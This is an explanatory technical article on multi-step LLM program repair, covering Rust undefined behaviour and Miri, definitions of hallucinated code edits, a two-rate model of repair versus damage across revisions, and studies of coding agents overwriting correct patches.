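# Detecting plausible but wrong code edits in multi-step LLM repair, and rolling back before errors compound

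## What a repair loop does, and what counts as a hallucinated edit

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. Early systems filled in templates, or tried small changes to the faulty code until its tests passed. Most newer systems use a large language model, and many run it in a repair loop, in which the model edits the code, a tool reports on the result, and the model edits again.

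Repeating the repair step helps because a compiler message or a failing test gives the model information it lacked when it wrote the edit. But an edit can compile, clear every reported error and still change what the program computes. In a loop, unlike in one-shot repair, every later edit then starts from the changed program.

### The loop, step by step

A repair loop starts from faulty code and a fault report, which might be a failing test, a compiler error or the output of an analysis tool.

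1. The loop puts the code and the report into the model's prompt, often with related files or notes on earlier attempts.
2. The model writes an edit. The loop applies it and so produces a new code state, meaning the exact contents of the code after that step.
3. A tool checks the new code state by compiling it, running tests on it or analysing it for a particular kind of fault.
4. If the tool reports nothing, the loop stops and returns the code. Otherwise the new report goes into the next prompt and the model edits again, until the report is empty or the loop reaches its limit on attempts.

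Real systems add steps to this loop. *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes RustBrain, which repairs programs written in Rust. It runs a fault detector and stops with "pass" if the detector finds nothing. If there are errors, one model call extracts features of the faulty code and another drafts several candidate solutions. Specialised agents (model calls with their own instructions) then carry out these solutions by replacing an unsafe operation with a safe one, adding an assertion or changing the logic. *AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system from an overlapping team that picks its next agent after each edit, based on the code's current state.

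A repair loop that saves code states as it runs can discard later edits and return to a saved state. The saved state is called a checkpoint, and returning to it is called a rollback. To decide when to roll back and to which checkpoint, the loop needs a way to compare states. RustBrain counts the errors that its fault detector reports and returns to the state with the fewest. AkiraRust uses an incorrectness score, which estimates how wrong a code state is using more than the error count. The error report in the prompt must also match the restored code, because a report from a different code state is stale evidence. If the loop restores old code but leaves the newer error message in the prompt, the model may try to fix a fault that the restored code doesn't have.

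Another revision can fix the code or break it. The repair rate α is the probability that one more revision corrects wrong code, and the damage rate β is the probability that it breaks correct code. A good check would stop the loop once the code is correct, but checks also err, either by accepting wrong code (a miss) or by rejecting correct code (a false alarm).

### Undefined behaviour and Miri

RustBrain and AkiraRust both target a class of fault that arises from `unsafe` code in Rust. Rust's compiler normally rules out memory errors before a program runs. Where it cannot verify an operation, the programmer can mark a block `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives unchecked array access as the typical case. To save time in a loop that runs often, the programmer guarantees that an index is in range, and the compiler leaves out the bounds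 check.

If that guarantee is false, the program has undefined behaviour, and the language guarantees nothing about what it does. According to *Behavior considered undefined*, a page of Rust's reference manual, this affects the entire program and not just the offending line. Jung and colleagues make an 8-bit integer out of uninitialised memory and then assert that it is less than, equal to or greater than zero. With optimisations on, the assertion fails under version 1.88 of the Rust compiler. Moving a print statement up one line makes the failure go away. Ordinary tests are therefore a poor guide, since a program with undefined behaviour may give correct answers until somebody changes an unrelated line.

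Miri is an interpreter that runs Rust programs and reports undefined behaviour. It executes an intermediate form of the program statement by statement, rather than compiling it to machine code, and tracks facts that a processor doesn't, such as which bytes the program has initialised and which block of memory each pointer may access. According to Jung and colleagues, it is the first tool that can find all the de-facto undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs.

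Miri checks a program while running it, one execution at a time. The RustBrain paper wrongly describes it as static analysis at compile time. The difference matters to anyone building a repair loop, because Miri doesn't check code that the execution never reaches, so a clean result is only as reliable as the inputs. This limitation is worse for programs with several threads. According to *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025), Miri runs a non-deterministic program in only one way unless the user asks it to try many random seeds, and even then it may not find every possible execution. When Jung and colleagues ran two small faulty programs under many seeds, Miri exposed a data race (unsynchronised access to the same memory) in around 90% of executions and a subtler memory-ordering fault in around 25%.

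A clean Miri run is good evidence that one execution stayed within the rules of the language, but Miri doesn't check whether the program computed the right answer. That requires a semantic check, meaning any test or judgement of whether code does what its author intended, beyond compiling and running without reported errors.

### A constructed example

The following function is a made-up example. It should add up the products of neighbouring elements, so that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 20.

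```rust
fn neighbour_products(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    for i in 0..v.len() {
        unsafe {
            sum += v.get_unchecked(i) * v.get_unchecked(i + 1);
        }
    }
    sum
}
```

When `i` reaches the last element, `i + 1` is one past the end. In Rust's standard library, calling `get_unchecked` with an out-of-range index is undefined behaviour even if the program never uses the result. The project description of Rust's *Miri* tool lists out-of-bounds accesses among the faults it can detect. The loop therefore gets a fault report, and the model has to edit the code.

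The right edit stops the loop one element earlier:

```rust
for i in 0..v.len().saturating_sub(1) {
```

`saturating_sub` handles the empty slice, whose length is 0. Plain subtraction would take that unsigned number below zero, but `saturating_sub` returns 0.

Now suppose that the model writes this instead:

```rust
for i in 0..v.len() / 2 {
```

Four elements make three neighbouring pairs, not two, so the sum comes out short. The edit still has some rationale, because the function works on pairs and four elements can be split into two separate pairs.

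| Input | Correct result | Half-length loop |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 8 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 20 | 8 |

The half-length loop stays in range on every input, so Miri will never report anything. If the only test uses [1, 2], the edit passes that too. It is then a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the available tests whether or not it is correct. A test on [1, 2, 3] would have failed.

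Many programmers would write `v.len() - 1` and forget the empty slice. In a debug build, that version stops with an overflow error on empty input, while the half-length version runs without error. A loop that ranked code states by counting reported failures would therefore rank the half-length version higher, even though it is wrong on almost every input and `v.len() - 1` is wrong only on the empty slice.

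If this function had the only fault, the loop now stops and returns the halved sum. If the file has another fault, the model moves on to it and leaves the halved sum in place. Any tests it later derives from the code will then expect 8.

In its best configuration with GPT-4, RustBrain produced code that passed Miri in 94.3% of cases, but code that both passed Miri and had an acceptable meaning in only 80.4%. So about one in seven of the repairs that passed Miri changed the code's meaning in a way the evaluators did not accept. Jiang and colleagues judged meaning with tests built from developers' own repairs, and they concede that this is somewhat subjective.

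### Three definitions of hallucination

Researchers call edits of this kind hallucinations, but the word covers rather different things from paper to paper.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a patch or intermediate artifact that looks plausible or coherent but is not faithfully grounded in the available repair evidence. Intermediate artifacts are what the model produces on the way to a patch, such as a statement of which tests expose the bug. A wrong intermediate artifact is an "understanding hallucination". A "repair hallucination" is a final patch that fails to compile, departs from the repair the developers intended, or passes the tests but violates the intended behaviour.

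The RustBrain paper defines hallucination by the trend in the error count. Jiang and colleagues count the errors that Miri detects after each iteration, and describe a growing sequence such as 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 as hallucination. They contrast this with 3, 1, 5, 2, 0, which fluctuates but ends at zero, and take that as a sign that the model can correct itself.

AkiraRust turns the idea into a number. The system gives every code state an incorrectness score based on the count of undefined behaviours, semantic consistency and structural soundness. The hallucination score of a run is the gap between the worst state it reached and the code it started from. Writing *E*(*t*) for the incorrectness score after step *t*, that is

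$$H = \max_t E(t) - E(0).$$

These definitions classify the half-length loop differently. Cai and colleagues would count it as a repair hallucination because it departs from what the function should do. By RustBrain's measure, the error sequence is 1, 0, the best possible result. AkiraRust's measure depends on the semantic part of the score. If that part detects the wrong sum and carries enough weight, *H* rises above zero. Otherwise, the code appears better than it did at the start and *H* is zero.

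The trend-based definitions can also count a sound edit as a hallucination. Removing one fault may let the program run code it never reached before, and new error reports from that code raise the count. A jump from 1 error to 5 can also lead to a failed repair in one run and to zero errors in another, and only the later steps show which. Jiang and colleagues found something like this when they varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Without rollback, the higher temperature gave both higher hallucination scores and a higher rate of successful repair, and they concluded that hallucinations have exploratory potential. That conclusion is reasonable for a temporary rise in a score, but it makes no sense for a wrong sum in the code that the loop finally returns.

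The evidence-based definition is more useful for someone building a loop. A hallucinated edit is one that looks reasonable but lacks support, either in the evidence about the bug or in what the program should do. However, the evidence may be too thin to show whether an edit is supported. In the AkiraRust paper, Jiang and colleagues describe a program that allocates memory with one alignment and frees it with another. The repair has to make the two alignments match, but which variable to change, and to what, depends on what the developer intended, and the error report doesn't include that information.

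### Single edits on 832 Java bugs

Cai and colleagues give the most detailed account of what unsupported edits look like. They used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that includes the faulty program, the developers' corrected program and the developers' tests for each bug. They kept the 832 bugs that built properly in their environment, had at least one failing test and were fixed within existing functions. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were competitive when the experiments began in November 2025. They accept that newer models may change the absolute numbers.

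Each model answered each task once, without tools or feedback, so the results describe the quality of a single edit before a repair loop has checked or corrected it.

In the baseline setting, the model saw only the faulty functions. The other three settings added tests and a side task, which was to identify the tests that trigger the bug, predict which lines those tests execute, or write more tests. The table shows how many of the 832 bugs received a patch that passed all the developers' tests.

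| Model | Functions only | Identify triggering tests | Predict executed lines | Write more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 (21.4%) | 222 (26.7%) | 308 (37.0%) | 293 (35.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 175 (21.0%) | 314 (37.7%) | 403 (48.4%) | 310 (37.3%) |
| GPT-5 | 219 (26.3%) | 378 (45.4%) | 465 (55.9%) | 387 (46.5%) |

The baseline is low partly because the model never saw a failing test and had to guess what the bug was. The setting that made the model predict executed lines also supplied the triggering tests, so the gain could come from tracing the execution, seeing the tests, or both.

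One comparison roughly isolates the value of a failing test. Some bugs had too many relevant tests for one prompt, so Cai and colleagues split the tests into batches. For 404 bugs, some batches held a triggering test and others held none. GPT-5 repaired 59 of these bugs only when it had a triggering test and 36 only when it didn't. Claude repaired 17 only when it had one and 50 only when it didn't. Cai and colleagues read this as Claude making worse use of the evidence. The counting method may also contribute, because a bug counted as repaired if any batch in the group succeeded, and where triggering tests are few, the group without them probably got more tries.

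In the side tasks, the models often misunderstood the bug, naming exactly the right set of triggering tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of bugs. Accuracy was higher on bugs that were repaired. GPT-5 had an average F1 score of 0.607 on the bugs it repaired and 0.214 on the rest, on a 0-to-1 scale that accounts for both omitted and wrongly included tests. In line prediction, 39 of the 44 worst predictions inspected by hand involved branches such as `if` and `switch`. But the link between understanding and repair is loose, since some passing patches came with a wrong account of the bug and some failing patches came with an accurate one. Builders can treat a model's explanation of its own edit as only a weak hint about the edit's quality.

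### What the compiler, the tests and a reader each catch

A patch that passes the developers' tests can still be wrong, so Cai and colleagues also inspected a sample of 812 repairs by hand. Two of them, with three to five years of Java experience each, compared the repairs with the developers' patches. Their initial agreement on repair labels was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82), and they resolved disagreements with two senior colleagues. They found repair hallucinations in 590 of the 812 repairs, or 72.7%.

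The categories are more informative than that total, which includes every patch that failed to compile or failed a test, along with the deceptive ones. The total also uses the developers' patch as the standard of intended meaning, so a harmless deviation might count against a model.

| Category | Count | What the patch does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong causal location | 271 | Changes code that did not cause the bug | Tests or inspection |
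| Wrong repair strategy | 109 | Changes relevant code in a fundamentally different way from the developers | Tests or inspection |
| Non-existent symbol | 65 | Uses a name that the project doesn't have | Compiler |
| Partial repair | 52 | Makes only some of the changes that the fix needs | Tests or inspection |
| Wrong boundary check | 20 | Puts a wrong condition in the right place | Tests or inspection |
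| Wrong API use | 15 | Calls a suitable library function incorrectly, or calls the wrong one | Tests or inspection |
| Extra conditions | 14 | Adds special cases beyond the developers' fix | Tests or inspection |
| Syntax or structure | 14 | Breaks the form of the program, for instance with a stray brace | Compiler |
| Test-specific overfitting | 12 | Handles the observed failure and leaves the bug | Inspection only |
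| Missing import | 11 | Uses a real library without declaring it | Compiler |
| Other | 7 | One-off errors | Varies |

In 45.9% of the hallucinations, the model changed code that had not caused the bug. Invented names, which people often associate with hallucination, are much rarer and the easiest to deal with.

**Caught by the compiler.** Ninety of the 590 broke compilation. For the bug Closure-1, the developers' fix introduced a variable called `removeGlobals`, but the model's patch referred to `removeGlobal`, which didn't exist. *RelRepair* (2025) has a similar case from another Java project, where ChatGPT's patch correctly tried to rebuild a hash table but called `rehashIfNecessary()`, a plausible name for a function the project didn't contain. These errors use up an iteration of the loop but rarely do more harm, because the compiler's message names the missing symbol and the next prompt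 can include it.

**Caught by tests.** The largest group of wrong edits compiles but fails at least one of the developers' tests. JacksonDatabind-3, a bug in a library that converts between Java objects and the JSON data format, illustrates partial repair. The developers changed two places where the code handles `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, but Claude's patch changed only one of them. An edit like this looks plausible on its own, and tests catch it only if one of them exercises the code it left unfixed. Cai and colleagues place partial repair among the categories that sometimes fail the tests and sometimes pass them.

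Chart-17 is a bug in a real library's code for copying a time series, the data behind a chart. When the series was empty, the old code tried to copy elements 0 to −1 and crashed. The developers rewrote the copying code to duplicate the underlying data properly. Claude's patch added a special case for the empty series and kept the old copying mechanism for everything else. The patch passed every test, and the error was caught only by inspection. Like the half-length loop, it removed the reported failure without producing the intended behaviour.

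Cai and colleagues report that 16.38% of the repair hallucinations were patches that passed all tests but were still wrong. That percentage doesn't give a whole number of patches out of the 590 hallucinations, but it does match 133 of all 812 inspected repairs, so it may be a share of the full sample. By their definitions, the 222 repairs without a hallucination must all have passed the tests. Depending on which total the percentage refers to, between 30% and 37% of the passing patches in the sample were wrong. A loop that stops at the first patch to pass would have returned those wrong patches.

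The rate of plausible but incorrect patches varies a lot with the kind of bug. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that repairs security vulnerabilities and competed in the final of AIxCC, a US government competition in automated repair. The paper reports 1 such patch among 33 intended vulnerabilities, which the organisers had planted, and 10 among 14 unintended ones. Fourteen is a small sample, but the difference is large. One inadequate patch wrapped a JSON-parsing call in an exception handler and returned `null` when parsing failed, which stopped the crash but left the fault in the parser. A loop that checks only whether the program still crashes would accept that edit.

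Clearing an error report and preserving behaviour therefore need separate measurements. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025), a study of automated fixes for warnings about possible `null` values, counts how many patches compile and remove their warning without adding new ones. It separately uses the projects' existing test suites to measure whether the program still behaves as before. In one of its examples, a baseline system's patch suppressed the error but broke the code that called the function.

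## How wrong edits build up over repeated repair

Whether code improves over many rounds of revision depends on how often the model fixes wrong code, how often it breaks correct code, and how likely the code was to be correct at the start.

### The two-rate model

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe this process with the repair rate α and the damage rate β. Let *q* be the probability that the current code state is correct. There are two ways for the code to be correct after one more revision. Either it was already correct and the revision didn't break it, which has probability *q*(1 − β), or it was wrong and the revision fixed it, which has probability (1 − *q*)α. Adding these gives the new probability:

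$$q' = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha.$$

Subtracting *q* from both sides gives the change from one revision:

$$q' - q = (1-q)\alpha - q\beta.$$

The first term is the expected gain from repairs and the second is the expected loss from damage. The loss is larger when *q*β > (1 − *q*)α, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.8. If the code has a 50% chance of being correct, another revision raises that chance by 15 percentage points. If it has a 90% chance, another revision lowers it by 5 points.

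The threshold is also the equilibrium of the process, because a revision raises *q* when it is below the threshold and lowers it when it is above. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for a loop that revises written specifications. If the rates stay constant, and aren't both 0 or both 1, then after *t* revisions

$$q_t - q^* = (1-\alpha-\beta)^t\,(q_0 - q^*), \qquad q^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

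At the equilibrium, repairs and damage cancel out on average, but a program that is correct after one round may still be wrong after the next.

Code that is already likely to be correct is harder to improve. A revision is worthwhile only if the repair rate α is greater than the damage rate β multiplied by *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of outputs that are already correct. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 when 75% of the outputs are correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even a perfect repair rate can't make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that already answer most questions correctly. A stronger model therefore needs a lower damage rate, or its extra revisions will do more harm than a weaker model's would.

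The half-length loop from the previous section is particularly bad because it triggers no error report. Nothing prompts the model to go back to it, so the repair rate for that fault is close to zero. With α = 0, each edit multiplies *q* by 1 − β. If each edit had a 5% chance of silently changing the program's behaviour, code that started out correct would have about a 60% chance of still being correct after ten edits.

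### Repair without tests or history

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates in a loop with very little evidence to work from. They picked 20 competitive programming problems at random, and 40 C++ submissions for each, some correct and some not. The median program was about 40 lines long. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then revised each program repeatedly.

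Wang-Lin and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the program might or might not contain bugs. They didn't include the problem statement, test results or earlier versions of the code, so the model had to work out the program's purpose from its code. They counted a version as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem.

They compared two ways of editing. In the first, the model fixed only the most important bug by specifying lines to find and their replacements. In the second, it rewrote the whole file. The table shows the rates at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable output, and the equilibrium that each pair of rates implies. Each row pools all revisions from either runs that began with correct code or runs that began with incorrect code.

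| Model | Edit format | Starting code | α | β | α/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small edits | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small edits | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small edits | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
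| Qwen2.5-7B | Small edits | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |

With small edits, the damage rate was more than four times the repair rate in every row. Whole-file rewrites did less damage. When Gemini rewrote whole files from incorrect starting code, its repair rate exceeded its damage rate, contrary to the paper's general conclusion that damage outpaces repair.

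Using the first row's rates, if all programs start out correct, 1 − 0.293 = 70.7% are still correct after one revision. After the second, the share is 0.707 × 0.707 + 0.293 × 0.062, or about 52%. It falls to 40% after the third, and the modelled share approaches 17% if the loop never stops.

The 17% is extrapolated from constant rates, which are a simplification. If the rates were constant, the process would approach the same equilibrium from any starting point, but Gemini's small edits imply an equilibrium of 17% when starting from correct code and 8% when starting from incorrect code. Programs also differ in how easily the LLM breaks them. At temperature 0, a given program always gets the same edit, so if Gemini leaves a correct program unchanged once, it will do so in every later round. The damage rate is then an average over many programs, some of which face no further risk. However,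 *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), which uses an earlier form of the same equation, reports nearly constant rates across rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Even so, builders can probably trust the constant-rate model for the next step or two, but not for the long-run limit.

Many of the runs ended in a cycle in which the model made a change, undid it and then made it again. In one example, Gemini replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k` in a line that used the length of a domain name, then reversed the change in the next round. Its explanation contradicted its edit both times. It argued that the length should be `l - k + 1` when it removed that expression, and criticised `l - k + 1` when it put it back. At temperature 0 and with no history in the prompt, a loop that returns to an earlier code state will repeat the same steps forever.

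Small edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need a compensating edit in the next round. To test whether the difference came from the written reasoning that accompanied small edits, they had the model reason before whole-file rewrites too, and concluded that the edit format caused the cycling. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect code, so whether such a loop returns a working program depends on the round in which it stops.

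Wang-Lin and colleagues made Qwen less eager to edit by finding a direction in its internal activations that tracks whether it judges code to be buggy. Pushing the activations away from "buggy" stopped the editing completely, so the loop kept every correct program and fixed none of the incorrect ones. In a small demonstration, the altered model accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!" although it recognised that the program should print "Hello, World!" Lowering the damage rate this way also lowers the repair rate. To improve the balance, the model has to get better at telling correct code from incorrect code.

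These results come from small models, short programs and a prompt that omitted the code's purpose. They show what can happen when a loop prompts a model to find bugs without giving it evidence of any, but they provide little evidence about loops with a good test suite.

### Forced revision with test results

Gao and colleagues supplied test results and still saw a model break programs it had already fixed. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revise 30 faulty Python functions based on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The model had to revise each function three times, even if the code was already correct. With six kinds of evidence and five random seeds, this gave 900 trajectories. A function counted as correct only if it passed the tests shown to the model and two further hidden sets.

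The clearest loss came in the 150 trajectories where the model received an up-to-date trace, which included the number of tests passed and details of up to three failures.

| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 123 (82.0%) | 101 (67.3%) | 104 (69.3%) |
| Correct at some point so far | 123 (82.0%) | 127 (84.7%) | 128 (85.3%) |

The second row can never fall, so reporting it alone would make more revisions appear to help. Of the 150 trajectories, 24 (16%) produced a correct program at some point but ended with an incorrect one.

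These figures give both rates for the second revision. Four of the 27 trajectories that were still wrong became correct for the first time, so α was about 15%. The other 97 correct programs must already have been correct after the first revision, so the model broke 26 of 123, and β was about 21%. The threshold is then 41%. Since 82% of the programs were correct before the second revision, the two-rate model implies that this revision should do harm, as it did.

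The rates can also change quickly. Every function started out wrong, and α was 82% in the first revision. It fell to 15% in the second, probably because the first revision had already fixed the easy cases. If the second revision's rates had continued, 58% of the programs would have been correct after the third, compared with the 69.3% that Gao and colleagues observed.

The share of correct programs dropped only when the model saw detailed traces, which gave by far the best first revision but then lost their advantage. When the model saw only whether the tests had passed or failed, 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0% of programs were correct after the three revisions. With no evidence, the shares were 68.7%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Gao and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule about whether more rounds help or hurt. They also stress that a sensible system wouldn't be forced to keep revising, and that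 stopping when the tests passed would have avoided many of the harmful revisions.

### Agents that overwrite their own work

These rates are easy to measure on short functions, but developers mostly use coding agents on whole repositories. An agent chooses its own steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 agent trajectories to find where failed attempts went wrong. The trajectories came from seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models) running in three agent frameworks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real GitHub issues in Python projects, and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four languages.

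Kim and colleagues compared each failed trajectory with a reference patch, the known fix for the issue, to check whether the agent had opened the right files, looked at the right functions and edited them. On SWE-bench Verified, using the frameworks SWE-Agent and OpenHands, the five more capable models edited the right functions in 61% to 69% of their failures but still produced a wrong patch. On PolyBench Verified, the share was 21% to 34%, because the agents more often failed to find or read the relevant code.

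They then sorted 914 of these wrong patches, all from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, by what had happened during the run.

| Category | Count | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 266 | 29.1% | At least three attempts to edit the right file, without settling on a fix |
| Near-correct, then corrupted | 97 | 10.6% | An edit resembled the reference patch, and a later edit overwrote or broke it |
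| Semantic error | 302 | 33.0% | Right place, wrong logic |
| Wrong function | 161 | 17.6% | Right file, wrong function within it |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% | Part of the fix or an edge case missing |
| No edit | 16 | 1.8% | The agent read the right file and never tried to edit it |

Kim and colleagues combine the first two categories as "coherence collapse", which they describe as reaching correct code and then overwriting or thrashing it. This is the largest group, at 39.7% of these failures. The share was 33.3% for GPT-5 and 48.5% for Qwen3-32B.

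That description is too strong for most of the cases. The sorting rule first removes runs whose edits overlapped substantially with the reference patch, and the "confused thrashing" cases come from the remaining runs. These agents had reached the right place in the code, but there is little sign that they had written the right fix. In one example, GPT-5 tried four times to edit Django's date-parsing code. Two attempts failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there, probably because of its own earlier edits. It then gave up and changed an unrelated file.

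The second category is closer to losing a correct repair, but it is also broad. To qualify, an agent's edits had to reproduce more than half of the lines the reference patch deletes and more than half of the tokens it adds. Kim and colleagues compared the 97 cases with the reference patches more closely and found 5 exact matches, 25 near matches, 66 partial matches and 1 that didn't match. The five exact matches passed the full test suite when submitted separately, so a saved copy would have rescued those runs. That makes 5 proven cases among 914 failures, and perhaps 30 if all the near matches were correct too.

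Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest. Nearly all of the increase came from thrashing, which rose from 10.5% to 52.9%. Thrashing could easily be the cause of the longer runs, since an agent that can't settle on a fix will take more steps. A long run also has more opportunities to reach the three attempts that thrashing requires. The near-correct category stayed at around 10% to 11% regardless of run length, so longer runs don't seem to cause agents to corrupt good edits.

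The categories depend on thresholds that one annotator chose after looking at 50 trajectories. When Kim and colleagues moved the thresholds slightly, the share of coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%. A second author labelled 100 failures independently and agreed well with the rule on three broad classes (Cohen's kappa of 0.80) and less well on the full set of categories (0.68). Most importantly for the two-rate model, Kim and colleagues classified only failures and didn't count how many correct patches the agents kept, so their results can't be used to calculate a damage rate.

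### Measurements on newer agents

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, come closer to one. They saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each distinct version, without showing the agent the results. These tests show when a correct patch first appeared and what happened to it afterwards. They tested five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table covers runs that produced a correct patch at some point.

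| Model | Benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke, then recovered | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-bench Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-bench Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | SWE-bench Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

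GPT-6 Luna broke a correct patch in 12% of these runs and recovered in about two-thirds of those cases. The other models also recovered more than half the time. The damage was far less than in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, but these agents had a description of the issue and could run their own tests.

They also spent most of the remaining time on things that couldn't break the patch. After the first correct version, 48% to 63% of the steps in successful runs were verification, such as running tests. Further source code edits made up only 2% to 6%, except for Seed-OSS-36B at 19%. The percentages in the table describe whole runs, so the risk from any one additional edit could be much higher.

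The comparison between models is rough because each model solved a different set of tasks and attempted each task only once. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 also kept working for a median of 10 steps after its first correct patch, but Cim and colleagues don't report how often it broke a correct patch. "Correct" here means that a patch passed the benchmark's tests, so some of these patches may be plausible but wrong.

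### When further revisions pay

Under the two-rate model, a loop that can repair most wrong programs and rarely damages correct ones will settle at a high proportion of correct programs, and further revisions will usually help.

Gao and colleagues found rates like this in a second experiment. In a free-running loop, the evidence affects which programs become correct, so later damage is hard to compare between kinds of evidence. They therefore saved one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 of the tasks. They then tested every kind of evidence on these same programs, with five seeds per task, for 135 single revisions of wrong code and 135 of correct code. They used the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

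| Evidence in the prompt | 7B: repaired | 7B: damaged | 14B: repaired | 14B: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed test trace | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| Pass or fail only | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| None | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Irrelevant text of matching length | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |

With a detailed, up-to-date trace, the equilibrium is 96% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one. At these rates, the loop should continue unless the code is already almost certain to be correct.

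The feedback doesn't explain the whole result, though. Without evidence, the smaller model damaged no correct programs, and the larger model repaired more programs than it did in any other condition. For the larger model, evidence mattered more for protecting correct code. It damaged 4 of the 135 correct programs with a current trace, 10 with no evidence, 17 with irrelevant text and even more with stale evidence. None of the differences between the rows in the table was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. HumanEval problems also describe what the function should do, which Wang-Lin and colleagues' prompt did not, and this description may matter as much as the test results. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that the smaller model had repaired before, so the repair rates are probably higher than they would be on new bugs.

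The smaller model damaged only 5 of 135 correct programs here (4%), compared with 21% in the second round of the forced-revision experiment. One difference is that this prompt allowed it to return the code unchanged. All five failures came from one task, on which the model returned a message that it was done but no code, and the software treated this as a broken patch. If the software had kept the current version instead, it would have recorded no damage.

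Reliable feedback also helps determine when a repair loop should stop. If the loop ends as soon as the tests pass, it never revises a correct program that passes them, so the damage rate no longer matters. *SAFEdit* (2026) describes a code-editing system that runs tests after each attempt and gives the editing model targeted feedback on failures. It passed the tests on 51.2% of tasks at the first attempt and on 68.6% within three, so the later attempts fixed more than a third of the initial failures. Success here means passing the tests, so these figures may include plausible but wrong patches.

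Bad feedback can make a model's results worse. *ExeCRE* (2026) compares methods that let a model correct its own code, and finds that two earlier ones, TextGrad and ConTested, often reported problems in programs that were already correct, which led to unnecessary edits. With ConTested, the share of problems solved stayed below what the models achieved without self-correction. The paper's own method estimates how reliable feedback is before acting on it, and its results with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving over successive rounds.

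Extra information can make a model break more working code, even if it is meant to help. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material another model had written to help it. The programs, instructions and revising model were the same in both cases. Reitich concludes that the two rates depend on the particular operation, its inputs and its mix of tasks, and aren't fixed properties of a model. A builder who changes the prompt or the tests has to measure them again.

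Erata and colleagues also measured how both rates changed after each revision in their own loop, which revises written specifications of old software. In each round, a model answers questions about the program's behaviour using only the specification, and any mismatch with answers taken from the code triggers a correction request. Claude Opus 4.6 did both the revising and the judging. Over seven revisions of the specifications for 13 programs, the share of held-out questions with matching answers rose from 59.0% to 93.2%.

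The repair rate fell from 0.63 in the first revision to between 0.24 and 0.44 in the last five, but the damage rate also fell, from 0.05 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The equilibrium implied by the two rates therefore stayed between 92% and 95% throughout, and the estimate from the first revision alone (92.4%) was close to the final result. Feedback also made a difference. On a slightly larger set of 15 programs, the full system reached 88.5%, while the same model reached 81.7% when it compared the specification with the code without the help of questions. Most of the gain came in the first revision. In the seventh revision on the 13 programs, 19 answers went from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong.

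## Checking what the edited code does

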